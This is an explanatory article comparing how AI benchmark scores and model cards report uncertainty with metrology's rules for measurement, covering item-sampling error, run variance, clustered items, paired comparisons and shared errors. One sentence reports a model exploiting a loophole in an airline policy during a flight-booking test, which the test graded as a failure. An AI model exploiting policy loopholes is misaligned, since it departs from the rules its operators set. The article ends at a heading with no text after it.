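# How AI evaluation reports state uncertainty, compared with the norms of metrology

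## What metrology requires of a stated result

In metrology, the science of measurement, a result is considered unfinished without a statement of its uncertainty, and that statement should cover every source of doubt that matters. Many AI benchmark scores, which give the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right, are published without any statement of uncertainty. Some come with an interval that accounts for the choice of questions, and fewer come with the variation between repeated runs. How much doubt these intervals leave out depends on how the score was produced.

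### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a list of questions or tasks, called items, each with a criterion for success. An evaluator puts each item in a prompt, which tells the model what to do and in what form to answer. Software then passes the prompt to the model and limits how long it may work. For tasks of several steps, the software also supplies tools and carries out the actions the model chooses. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the test and adds up the results, from the agent harness, which lets the model act. The word "harness" alone covers both, including their tools, limits and settings, and an agent's score always reflects the model and its harness together.

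Next, a grader scores each answer. The grader may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a person or a second language model, which evaluators call a judge. Finally, evaluators average the scores. A model that gets 410 of 500 items right scores 82 percent.

Repeating a test will probably give a different figure, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Anthropic describes each task as having its own success rate, perhaps 90 percent on one and 50 percent on another, and so recommends several attempts per task. The evaluator then has to choose how to combine the results. If an agent succeeds in 75 percent of attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42 percent, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is about 98 percent. Evaluators use all three kinds of figure, though here they describe the same agent on the same task.

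Agent tests also have more parts that can differ between evaluators. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, excluded agent tests from its best-practice document, partly because the design of the agent's software and the configuration of its sandbox raise separate methodological questions.

### The guide and its reach

In 1977 laboratories had no agreed way of expressing uncertainty, and the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, took up the problem. Its bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all of them wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on which one. In 1980 a working group with experts from 11 laboratories met and wrote a short text, Recommendation INC-1. A group under the International Organization for Standardization later expanded it into the Guide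 to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM).

The current version of the guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which eight international organisations run together. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008) is the same guide under another title, and the standards bodies confirmed it in August 2025. Its companion, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), defines the terms.

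These requirements may not apply to a language model's test score. In clause 1.2, JCGM confines the guide mainly to well-defined physical quantities with an essentially unique value, and the share of exam questions a model answers correctly is not a physical quantity. But the same clause also allows for phenomena that depend on other parameters, in which case the thing to measure is the set of quantities that describes the dependence. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a new introduction to the whole suite, goes further by allowing the property to belong to a virtual object and the process to be essentially computational. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 with a draft guideline, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such tests a common measurement instrument but acknowledges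 that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

A measurement in the full sense involves comparison with a standard, such as a reference mass, through which the result can be traced to a unit. Benchmark scores have no such link to a unit, so metrology's rules on traceability apply poorly to them. Its rules on reporting do apply, because they require only a count or average that several factors could have changed.

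### Measurand, error and uncertainty

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, and its definition needs enough detail for the accuracy required. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. Measuring its length to the nearest millimetre requires no further specification. At the scale of a micrometre, the bar's expansion with heat matters, so the definition has to include a temperature and a pressure, and perhaps how the bar is supported. Any detail missing from the definition adds to what JCGM's vocabulary calls definitional uncertainty, which is the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice when measuring that measurand.

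"The accuracy of model M on benchmark B" is an incomplete description of a measurand, like the length of the bar without its temperature. Even what counts as success can be unclear. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from the benchmark τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer, but the test as written counted this as a failure. Whether that grade is right depends on whether the measurand is agreement with the expected solution or service to the customer. NIST's *New Report*, which announces a 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, lists conflating different notions of performance among the faults of common practice.

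Metrology distinguishes error from uncertainty. Error is the result minus the true value, so nobody can know it exactly without knowing the true value. Uncertainty quantifies the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given what is known. A result can be very close to the true value and still have a large uncertainty, or it can be far off with a small stated uncertainty because of an effect that nobody has recognised.

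When a laboratory recognises a significant systematic effect, JCGM expects it to correct the result and include the uncertainty of the correction. In a note to clause 6.3.1, JCGM advises against enlarging the interval instead, except in very special circumstances. Uncertainty does not cover blunders in recording or analysing data. On these principles, an evaluator who finds a bug in a scoring script should fix it and publish a new score rather than widen the error bar.

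Two further terms describe how closely results agree. Repeatability is the closeness of results when the same operator repeats a measurement with the same procedure and instrument, in the same place, over a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness of results when such conditions change, for example when another laboratory uses its own equipment. JCGM adds in its vocabulary that a specification of these conditions should state, as far as practical, which changed and which did not. Running one model twice on the same items with the same settings checks repeatability, and the variation between the runs is called run variance. Having another organisation run the benchmark on its own harness checks reproducibility, which can be poor even when repeated runs on one harness agree closely.

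### Putting a number on doubt

A standard uncertainty is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. When a result depends on several inputs, the combined standard uncertainty merges their standard uncertainties into one figure. Multiplying this by a coverage factor, k, usually between 2 and 3, gives the expanded uncertainty, which defines an interval meant to contain a large fraction of the plausible values. If the distribution is roughly normal and there is enough data, k = 2 gives a level of confidence of about 95 percent and k = 3 about 99 percent.

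The coverage factor has to appear beside the result because the sign ± is ambiguous. In a score of 82 ± 2, the 2 could be one standard deviation, which would make the 95 percent interval about 78 to 86, or 80 to 84 could already be the 95 percent interval. JCGM asks laboratories to avoid ± for a plain standard uncertainty wherever possible, since readers tend to take it for a high-confidence interval. It also allows the term "confidence interval" only under certain conditions, including that every component of the uncertainty comes from the statistical analysis of repeated observations.

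The guide calls such analysis a Type A evaluation. For n independent observations with standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty of their mean is s/√n. In one of the guide's examples, 20 temperature readings have a mean of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the mean is 1.49/√20, or 0.33 °C.

A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or general experience. If a certificate gives an uncertainty of 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", the standard uncertainty is 80 micrograms. If one knows only that a value lies within ±a of the estimate, with all parts of the range equally likely, the standard uncertainty is a/√3.

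JCGM treats Type A and Type B figures alike in every later step. Type B figures may look like guesswork, but JCGM points out that Type A figures can also be unreliable when the sample is small. With ten observations from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain by 24 percent, and with 50 it is still uncertain by 10 percent. The two types also don't correspond to "random" and "systematic" effects, since either kind of effect can be evaluated either way. An AI evaluator who can run only one prompt once has not tested the effect of the prompt, but that does not justify entering zero for it. The evaluator could still allow for it by using the spread that other people have found on similar benchmarks.

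Clause 4.3.10 also prohibits a laboratory from counting an effect twice, which would overstate the uncertainty. An AI evaluator would do this by adding a separate allowance for prompts when the prompt already varied between the repeated runs.

### How the components combine

Suppose the result y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. For each input there is a sensitivity coefficient c, the partial derivative of y with respect to that input, which tells how far the result moves when the input moves by one unit. With independent inputs the combined standard uncertainty u(y) follows from

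u²(y) = c₁²u²(x₁) + c₂²u²(x₂) + …

with one term per input. Because squares add, large components swamp small ones: 10 and 1 combine to 10.05. Refining the small one further is wasted work, and omitting the large one ruins the total.

When inputs are correlated, each pair contributes an extra term. For two inputs with correlation coefficient r, the formula becomes

u²(y) = c₁²u²(x₁) + c₂²u²(x₂) + 2c₁c₂u(x₁)u(x₂)r

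JCGM shows how large the correlation term can be with ten 1,000-ohm resistors joined in series, all calibrated against one standard resistor whose standard uncertainty is 0.1 ohm. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so the chain's standard uncertainty is 1 ohm. The formula for independent inputs wrongly gives 0.32 ohm, about a third of that.

The same reasoning applies to averages, and for benchmarks it is perhaps the most useful passage in the guide. In annex E JCGM considers n readings that all share an unknown offset. Leaving aside a scale factor that the committee also includes, the uncertainty of the mean is

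u² = u²(offset) + s²/n

Taking more readings shrinks the last term but does not change the offset. A benchmark average has this form whenever something affects all the items at once, such as a judge that is slightly too lenient throughout or a time limit that cuts off long answers. Adding ten thousand items would make the score look more precise without reducing the uncertainty from these shared effects.

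Annex H of the guide gives a worked example. A laboratory wants to know the length at 20 °C of a gauge block, a small bar with a nominal length of 50 millimetres. It compares the block five times with a reference block of known length and adds the average difference to that length. Four components contribute to the uncertainty of the result to first order.

| Component | Basis for the figure | Contribution (nanometres) |
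|---|---|---|
| Length of the reference block | Calibration certificate: 75 nm with k = 3 | 25 |
| Measured difference in length | Repeated readings, plus the certificate of the comparing instrument | 9.7 |
| Difference in temperature between the blocks | Estimated bounds of ±0.05 °C | 16.6 |
| Difference in thermal expansion | Estimated bounds of ±1 millionth per °C | 2.9 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | Square root of the sum of squares | 32 |

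For a level of confidence of about 99 percent, the coverage factor here is 2.92, so the laboratory reports 50.000838 mm ± 0.000093 mm and states the factor. A further term, which the simple formula ignores, would raise the standard uncertainty from 32 to 34 nanometres. The scatter of the five readings accounts for only 5.8 nanometres. Most of the total comes from the certificate of the reference block and from a temperature difference that nobody measured. If the laboratory had reported only the standard error of its repeated readings, it would have published less than a fifth of the real uncertainty, and it could not have detected the omission from those readings.

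### The reporting norms

The central rule, clause 3.1.2 of JCGM's 2008 guide, is that a result is only an estimate of the measurand and so is complete only when accompanied by a statement of its uncertainty. Recommendation INC-1 calls for a complete list of the uncertainty components, with the method used to obtain the value of each, and requires a laboratory to state any multiplying factor. Clauses 7.1.4 and 7.2.3 of the guide add a full description of how the measurand is defined and an analysis that others can follow and recalculate. Metrologists call the resulting document an uncertainty budget, which JCGM's vocabulary defines as a statement of an uncertainty, its components, and their calculation and combination.

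A laboratory may ignore an uncertainty component whose contribution is insignificant, but under clause 4.7 of the 2023 introduction it should not omit a source that contributes meaningfully. JCGM warns that such omissions make results that should be compatible appear incompatible and lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets a specification. It gives the same warning about ignoring dependencies between inputs without justification.

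Clause 3.3.2 of the older guide lists ten possible sources of uncertainty, beginning with incomplete definition of the measurand and ending with variation between repeated observations. Several translate easily to AI evaluation. Unrepresentative sampling corresponds to a set of items that does not represent the ability being measured, and personal bias in reading an instrument corresponds to bias in the grader. If independent determinations of one measurand show that the measurement model behind an uncertainty budget is incomplete, JCGM calls for revising the model. The scatter that the stated budgets do not account for is called dark uncertainty.

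A stated uncertainty should be realistic, without an added safety margin. Before 1980 many laboratories deliberately reported "safe" uncertainties that were too large. JCGM rejects that practice because overstatement can lead, for example, to the purchase of needlessly expensive instruments. Understatement can lead people to trust a value too much, with consequences that the committee says can be "embarrassing or even disastrous".

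### What accredited laboratories must do

Testing and calibration laboratories must meet some of these requirements to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. *M3003 The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023), a guide from UKAS, the British accreditation service, describes this standard as the basis for accrediting laboratories internationally. When evaluating uncertainty, laboratories must identify the contributions to it under clause 7.6 and, according to a summary by ANSI, the American standards institute, account for all the significant ones, including those from sampling.

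An accredited laboratory must evaluate uncertainty but does not always have to report it. ILAC (2021), the global association for laboratory accreditation, quotes clause 7.8.3.1 c, which says that, where the interpretation of the results requires it, a test report must include the uncertainty when it bears on the validity or use of the results, when the customer asks for it, or when it affects conformity to a specification limit. The vocabulary also permits a single value where the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose, and notes that this is the common way to express a result in many fields. It would be unfair to hold AI developers to a stricter rule than testing laboratories, but readers who use benchmark scores to decide which of two models is better, or whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, are in the situation the clause describes, since a small difference or a near miss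 means little without the uncertainty.

ILAC encourages laboratories to report uncertainty routinely, normally as an expanded uncertainty at about 95 percent coverage with the coverage factor k. If a laboratory cannot reasonably evaluate some components of the uncertainty, ILAC's guidelines suggest a disclaimer in the report, for example that the stated figure does not include the uncertainty from sampling. An AI developer could easily add such a sentence. However, ISO/IEC 17025 is binding only on laboratories that want to show their competence under it, and the practices NIST drafted for benchmark evaluations are voluntary.

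Six questions drawn from these norms can be put to any published AI score:

1. Has the publisher defined the measurand, including the items, prompt, harness, number of attempts and rule for success, and said whether the score is about these items alone or about a wider range of tasks? Clause 7.2.3 of the 2008 guide calls for a full description.
2. Does any statement of uncertainty accompany the score, as clause 3.1.2 requires?
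3. Can a reader tell whether the figure after ± is a standard or an expanded uncertainty, and with what coverage factor or level of confidence? INC-1 makes the factor compulsory.
4. Has the publisher listed the components behind the figure and the way each was evaluated? This also comes from INC-1.
5. Which sources that could matter are missing, such as the prompt, the grader, the harness or repeated runs, and does the publisher disclose the gap? Clause 4.7 of the 2023 introduction covers the omission, and the ILAC guidelines the disclosure.
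6. Has the publisher allowed for effects that many items share, or treated every item as independent? Clause 5.2 of the 2008 guide, where the ten resistors appear, explains why the answer can change the interval severalfold.

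## What the usual benchmark error bar covers

The usual error bar on a benchmark score covers one source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. Another set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score, and the bar shows roughly how different. The current practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The formulas come from textbook statistics, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models had already included simple intervals. Miller, who works at Anthropic, collected the formulas for use with language models and added advice on repeated runs, grouped questions and comparisons between models. Later papers mostly address cases where the simple formulas fail or where readers could misunderstand what they measure.

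### From a score to an interval

Miller asks evaluators to imagine that the n items of a benchmark are a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of similar items. Suppose the model would get a share p of that population right. A randomly drawn item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a score is p − p², or p(1 − p). For n independent items the variances add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the total score by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

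SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator uses the observed score instead. If a model scores 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198) = 0.0213, or 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about ±4.2 points, from 85.8 to 94.2. Halving that interval would take four times as many questions, or 792.

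If items can earn partial credit, p(1 − p) is no longer the right variance. The standard error is then s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item scores. JCGM gives the same formula for repeated readings. Miller found that the Llama 3 report used p(1 − p) even for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

### Reading the bar

A bar of one standard error on each side is about half as wide as a 95 percent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way. With normally distributed errors, the shorter bar contains the true value only about 68 percent of the time. Arawjo (2026) argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers treat it as nearly certain to contain the true value.

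Readers also tend to judge the difference between two scores by whether their error bars overlap. However, bars that look identical on a chart can represent either 95 percent intervals or one standard error. Suppose two independent scores have bars of equal length that just touch. If the bars are 95 percent intervals, two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large only about 0.6 percent of the time. If the bars show one standard error, the figure is about 16 percent.

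A reader who knows the number of items can sometimes work out what an unlabelled error bar means. For a score of 90 percent on 198 right-or-wrong items, one standard error is ±2.1 percentage points and a 95 percent interval is ±4.2. A bar of ±0.7 matches neither and probably shows something else, such as the variation between runs. Without the number of items, the reader can't tell, because 90 ± 2.1 could also be a 95 percent interval from a test of about 800 items.

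The check works because the bar depends only on the score and the number of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that the standard errors in the Llama 3 tables are a simple function of the accuracy and so add no information. A careless evaluator and a careful one will therefore report the same bar if their scores and item counts match.

### What repeated runs reduce

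Let x be the model's success rate on an item, which varies from item to item and averages p. The total variance p(1 − p) then has two parts:

- v(items), the variance of x between items, which equals the average of x² minus p²
- v(runs), the average of x(1 − x), which comes from the model's varying answers to the same item and equals p minus the average of x²

The two add up to p − p², as they should. If the evaluator runs every item K times and averages, the squared standard error is

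SE² = (v(items) + v(runs)/K)/n

More runs reduce only the second part. More items reduce both.

Suppose that the model that scored 90 percent on 198 items solves 80 percent of the items every time and the other 20 percent half the time. Then v(runs) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and v(items) is 0.04. One run gives a standard error of 2.1 points and five runs give 1.6, but more runs cannot bring it below 1.4. Another model with the same score might always solve the same 90 percent of the items and always fail the rest. Its v(runs) is zero, so repeating the test would not reduce its standard error.

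A single run can't distinguish these two models, but it gives the correct total for both, so the usual interval from one run already includes ordinary run variance. Adding a separate allowance for that variance would count it twice, which JCGM's guide rules out.

With several runs, the evaluator should estimate v(runs) from the results on each item. Some evaluators instead use the standard deviation of the K overall scores, which gives a much less precise estimate. In Wang's simulation with 100 items and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of the item-level estimate. This method also leaves out v(items), so the resulting error bars are not item-sampling intervals, even if they look similar.

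How many runs are worth paying for depends on the price of a new item. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the best number for a fixed budget as

K = √(v(runs)/v(items) × cost of an item/cost of a run)

In the example, if writing and checking a new item costs 100 times as much as one answer, the best K is about 11. If new items cost nothing, it is best to run each item once and use the whole budget to cover more items. On the programming problems they tested, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14 percent for the median model.

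Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, to get rid of run variance. If a model's success rates on true-or-false items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between items is 1/12, and repeated runs can remove the rest of the variance. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. This eliminates run variance but triples the variance between items to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

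### Items that come in groups

So far every item has counted as an independent draw, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into ten languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller's correction adds a term to the squared standard error. For every ordered pair of different items in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score, then sums the products and divides by n². The term is positive if the model tends to get items in a group right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the simple one. The ratio was 1.9 for MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems,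 each in ten languages, and 1.1 for the reading test RACE-H.

For groups of equal size m, survey statisticians use a shorter formula. They multiply the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. If the 198 items were three questions on each of 66 passages and ρ were 0.5, the variance would double, and the standard error would rise from 2.1 to 3.0 points.

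*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this kind of prediction on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of mathematics problems generated from templates. With a small mathematics model, scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The simple interval kept almost the same width, so it contained the right value only about half the time. Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software repositories. There the repository accounted for a median of about 3 percent of the variance in outcomes.

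The correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that neither simple nor clustered intervals reached their stated coverage on small simulated tests. Intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups did, but the data were simulated from that same model, which favours it. Qiu's remedy is to take ρ from earlier results on similar items. This brings outside information into the uncertainty budget, as a Type B evaluation does in metrology.

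### Two models on the same items

To compare models A and B from their published bars, a reader can combine the two standard errors as the square root of the sum of their squares. This wastes information if both models answered the same items. Hard items tend to be hard for both, and much of that shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts the scores item by item. The variance of the difference is

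u²(A − B) = u²(A) + u²(B) − 2 cov(A, B)

where the last term is the covariance of the two average scores.

Suppose both models solve 164 of the 198 items, A alone solves 14, B alone solves 6 and neither solves the remaining 14. A scores 89.9 percent and B 85.9, a lead of 4.0 points. Combining the separate error bars gives a 95 percent interval of ±6.4 points for the difference. The paired calculation, which depends only on the 20 items where the models disagree, gives ±4.4. Both intervals include zero, but the paired one only narrowly.

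Averaging over repeated runs helps more when comparing two models on the same items than when reporting a single score. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the item difficulty they share but not each model's run variance, which therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that run variance usually exceeded the variance between items. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two typical models scoring about 50 percent must differ by 11 points for significance if the evaluator neither pairs the results nor averages over runs. Either step alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

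Miller's planning formula gives a similar result for 198 items. Under plausible assumptions about difficulty and correlation, an evaluator with one run per model has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points. With ten runs per model, the difference detectable at that rate falls to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same probability would take about 969 items, even without any run variance.

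A separate error bar for each model cannot show any of this, because the covariance depends on both models' results. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired differences with their standard errors. Publishing each model's result on every item would also let readers compare any two models themselves.

### Small tests and extreme scores

The factor of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. On a short test the approximation can be poor, especially near 0 or 100 percent, where the distribution of scores is lopsided. The standard error also depends on the observed score, so a model that scores close to 100 percent by luck gets a shorter error bar too.

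The results can be absurd. A model that solves 20 of 20 items has a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 percent, while one that solves 19 has an interval from 85 to 105 percent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 items and found that, at 100 items, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly resamples the observed results, also did poorly on small tests. If all 20 answers are correct, every resample is all correct too, so the interval again has zero width.

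They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the observed score. It runs from 84 to 100 percent for a score of 20 out of 20, and from 76 to 99 percent for 19 out of 20. The Bayesian interval starts with all accuracies equally likely and updates on the results.

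Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran further simulations for tests of 15 to 100 items and also chose the Wilson interval for single right-or-wrong scores. For paired comparisons, an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. No bootstrap method reached its stated coverage on paired right-or-wrong scores, even with 100 items.

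These corrections are easy to make but change little on a medium-sized test. For a score of 90 percent on 198 items, the Wilson interval is 85.0 to 93.4 percent, compared with 85.8 to 94.2 percent from the normal approximation. Ignoring strong grouping among the items would cause a much larger error.

### These items or all items like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two measurands: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. This distinction addresses an objection an evaluator could raise, that a benchmark has no item-sampling error because everyone uses the same fixed items and nobody drew them at random.

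NIST tested 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For GPQA Diamond, it shows that the usual calculation gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The publication also proposes a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each item together. This gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. The regression also separates variation between items from variation in the answers to a single item. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the task about small tables of data, their answers to each item were more consistent, but the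 items differed more from one another. The reverse was true on the task about formal fallacies. Tasks with the same average can therefore have quite different uncertainties for the two measurands.

For a fixed benchmark, the objection is correct. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50 percent every time, so there is no sampling noise, yet the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.6 points on 198 items. In general, only the run variance contributes, so the squared standard error is v(runs)/(nK).

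The table uses the earlier example of a model that solves 80 percent of 198 items every time and the rest half the time. The last row shows the common mistake of pooling all the answers from repeated runs as if each came from a new item.

| Standard error, in points | 1 run | 5 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all similar items | 2.13 | 1.59 | 1.42 |
| Accuracy on these 198 items | 1.59 | 0.71 | 0 |
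| All answers pooled | 2.13 | 0.95 | 0 |

With five runs, the pooled figure is too small for the first measurand and too large for the second. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about a factor of two in both directions on their programming problems.

Accepting the objection therefore gives a narrower bar, but a publisher who uses it should limit the conclusion to the questions in the benchmark. Wang thinks a fixed set is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Most readers want to know how well a model does science or writes software, not how it does on 198 particular questions. A publisher with only one run per item also cannot calculate the narrower bar, because v(runs) cannot be estimated from a single run. However, v(runs) cannot exceed p(1 − p), so the usual standard error is a safe upper limit for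 ordinary run variance.

The wider claim has its own weakness, because a benchmark's items may be unrepresentative. The item-sampling interval may then have a reasonable width but be centred on the wrong value. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent LeetCode problems available and acknowledge that these were not a random sample of any larger population. Under either reading, the prompt, grader and harness could still have changed the score.

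### Errors that every item shares

JCGM's formula for readings with a common offset already implies that more items cannot reduce an error they all share. If such an error adds the same unknown amount b to every score, the score on item i is sᵢ = tᵢ + b, where tᵢ is the score without the shift. The average of n copies of b is still b, so for any number of items

average(s) = average(t) + b

The scores themselves give no warning. An evaluator estimates the standard error from the differences between each item's score and the average, and in those differences b cancels:

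sᵢ − average(s) = tᵢ − average(t)

The printed bar would therefore be the same whether b were zero or ten points, except when items are scored right or wrong. In that case a shift changes the success rates, which can slightly alter the bar through p(1 − p), but the bar still does not account for the shift itself.

The next table uses a score of 90 percent and a shared error with a standard uncertainty of 2 points, a figure chosen only for illustration.

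| Items | Printed 95% interval | Interval with the shared error | Actual coverage of the printed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | ±4.2 | ±5.7 | 85% |
| 1,980 | ±1.3 | ±4.1 | 47% |
| 19,800 | ±0.4 | ±3.9 | 16% |

Using a hundred times as many items makes the reported interval ten times narrower but reduces the real uncertainty by less than a third. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in simulations, where coverage fell as the number of items grew.

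The only way to average out a shared error is to vary its source. In Messing's variance formula, the variance from the main effect of prompt wording shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and the variance from the main effect of the judge shrinks as the number of judges grows. The number of items affects neither. Clustered standard errors don't capture a shift common to the whole benchmark, because all the items then belong to one cluster, and a single cluster gives no way to estimate the variation between clusters.

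Comparing two models on the same items removes a shared error only if the error affects both models equally. A judge that scores both models too leniently may leave the difference between them intact. But if the judge gives higher scores to one model's style, neither pairing the items nor adding more of them will remove that bias from the difference.

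## What developers publish in model reports

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a few test scores in a short announcement and a longer model report, also called a system card or model card. The report describes the tests in more detail and adds the results of safety testing. Neither document follows a fixed format, so each developer decides for each test whether to include an error bar and what it should cover.

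### The scores a company chooses to highlight

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers named when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2 percent were named by only one developer, and 38.5 percent for only one model. The few in wide use included GPQA Diamond, the programming test LiveCodeBench and the mathematics competition AIME 2025. Developers disagreed about what the benchmarks measure, and the same company sometimes presented one benchmark as a test of different abilities in different announcements.

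A published score is harder to check if only one company reports a result on that benchmark, because there are no rivals' scores to compare it with and an error in the set-up could go unnoticed.

Choosing which scores to highlight can also mislead readers, even if every error bar is correct. Suppose a company compares two equally good models on 20 independent benchmarks. On average, one of the 20 will show a difference significant at the 95 percent level by chance. If the company announces only that benchmark, its interval does not account for the other 19. Baack and colleagues argue that companies use highlighted benchmarks more as flexible tools for telling a story of progress than as standardised measurements. They did not study model cards, however, so a company may have published its less flattering results there.

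### Headline scores in a recent system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Their successors followed in November and are described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Practice differs between developers, so the September card is only one example, but it contains almost every kind of error bar a reader is likely to see.

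The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's report opens with a 14-row summary table that gives no uncertainty interval for any score. According to a note below the table, the standard for the new model is to average five trials at maximum effort with default sampling settings. Anthropic mostly copies competitors' scores from their developers' reports or from leaderboards, so scores in the same row may come from different harnesses.

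The best score in each row is in bold. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 programming problems, Claude Opus 5 has the bold score of 89.5 percent, and Fable 5.1 scored 89.1 percent. The gap of 0.4 points is about one problem, while the standard error of either score could be as large as 1.8 points.

Press reports repeat such figures without error bars. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing, against 68.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two months earlier, Anthropic had put the standard error on that benchmark at 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model it tested. If the new scores have independent errors of that size, the 95 percent interval for the difference is at least ±9.7 points, which is more than the 6.5-point lead. A paired comparison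 might still confirm the lead, but that would require both models' results on each task.

Later pages of the card are more informative than its summary table. The table below covers eight of the card's tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from the safety chapters.

| Test | Items | Runs per item | Uncertainty in text or caption | Harness or grader | Other effects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
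| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10 or 15 | Standard error, ±1.6 to 2 points | Claude Code | Choice of sandbox provider, no figure |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 10 or 12 | Standard error, ±3.5 to 4.5 points | Claude Code, hidden tests | None |
| Chartography | 100 | 5 | "95% CI" | Answer ranges set by experts | None |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 1,235 | 5 | ± 0.92, unlabelled | In-house harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Fewer tools than in the public harness, no figure |
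| Toolathlon Verified | 108 | 3 | None, but three success rates | In-house harness, automatic checks | Failed runs on the public leaderboard, about 3 points |
| DRACO | 100 | Not given; 5 gradings per answer | None | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Choice of judge, 10 to 25 points |
| Global MMLU | Not given | 1 | None | No tools or customised system prompt | None |
| VCT | Not given | Not given | Bootstrap 95% interval | Updated version of the test | Old against new version, 3 to 4 points |

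The chapter describes harnesses and judges much more fully than the prompts given to the model, and it contains no score averaged over several wordings of a prompt.

### What a caption leaves open

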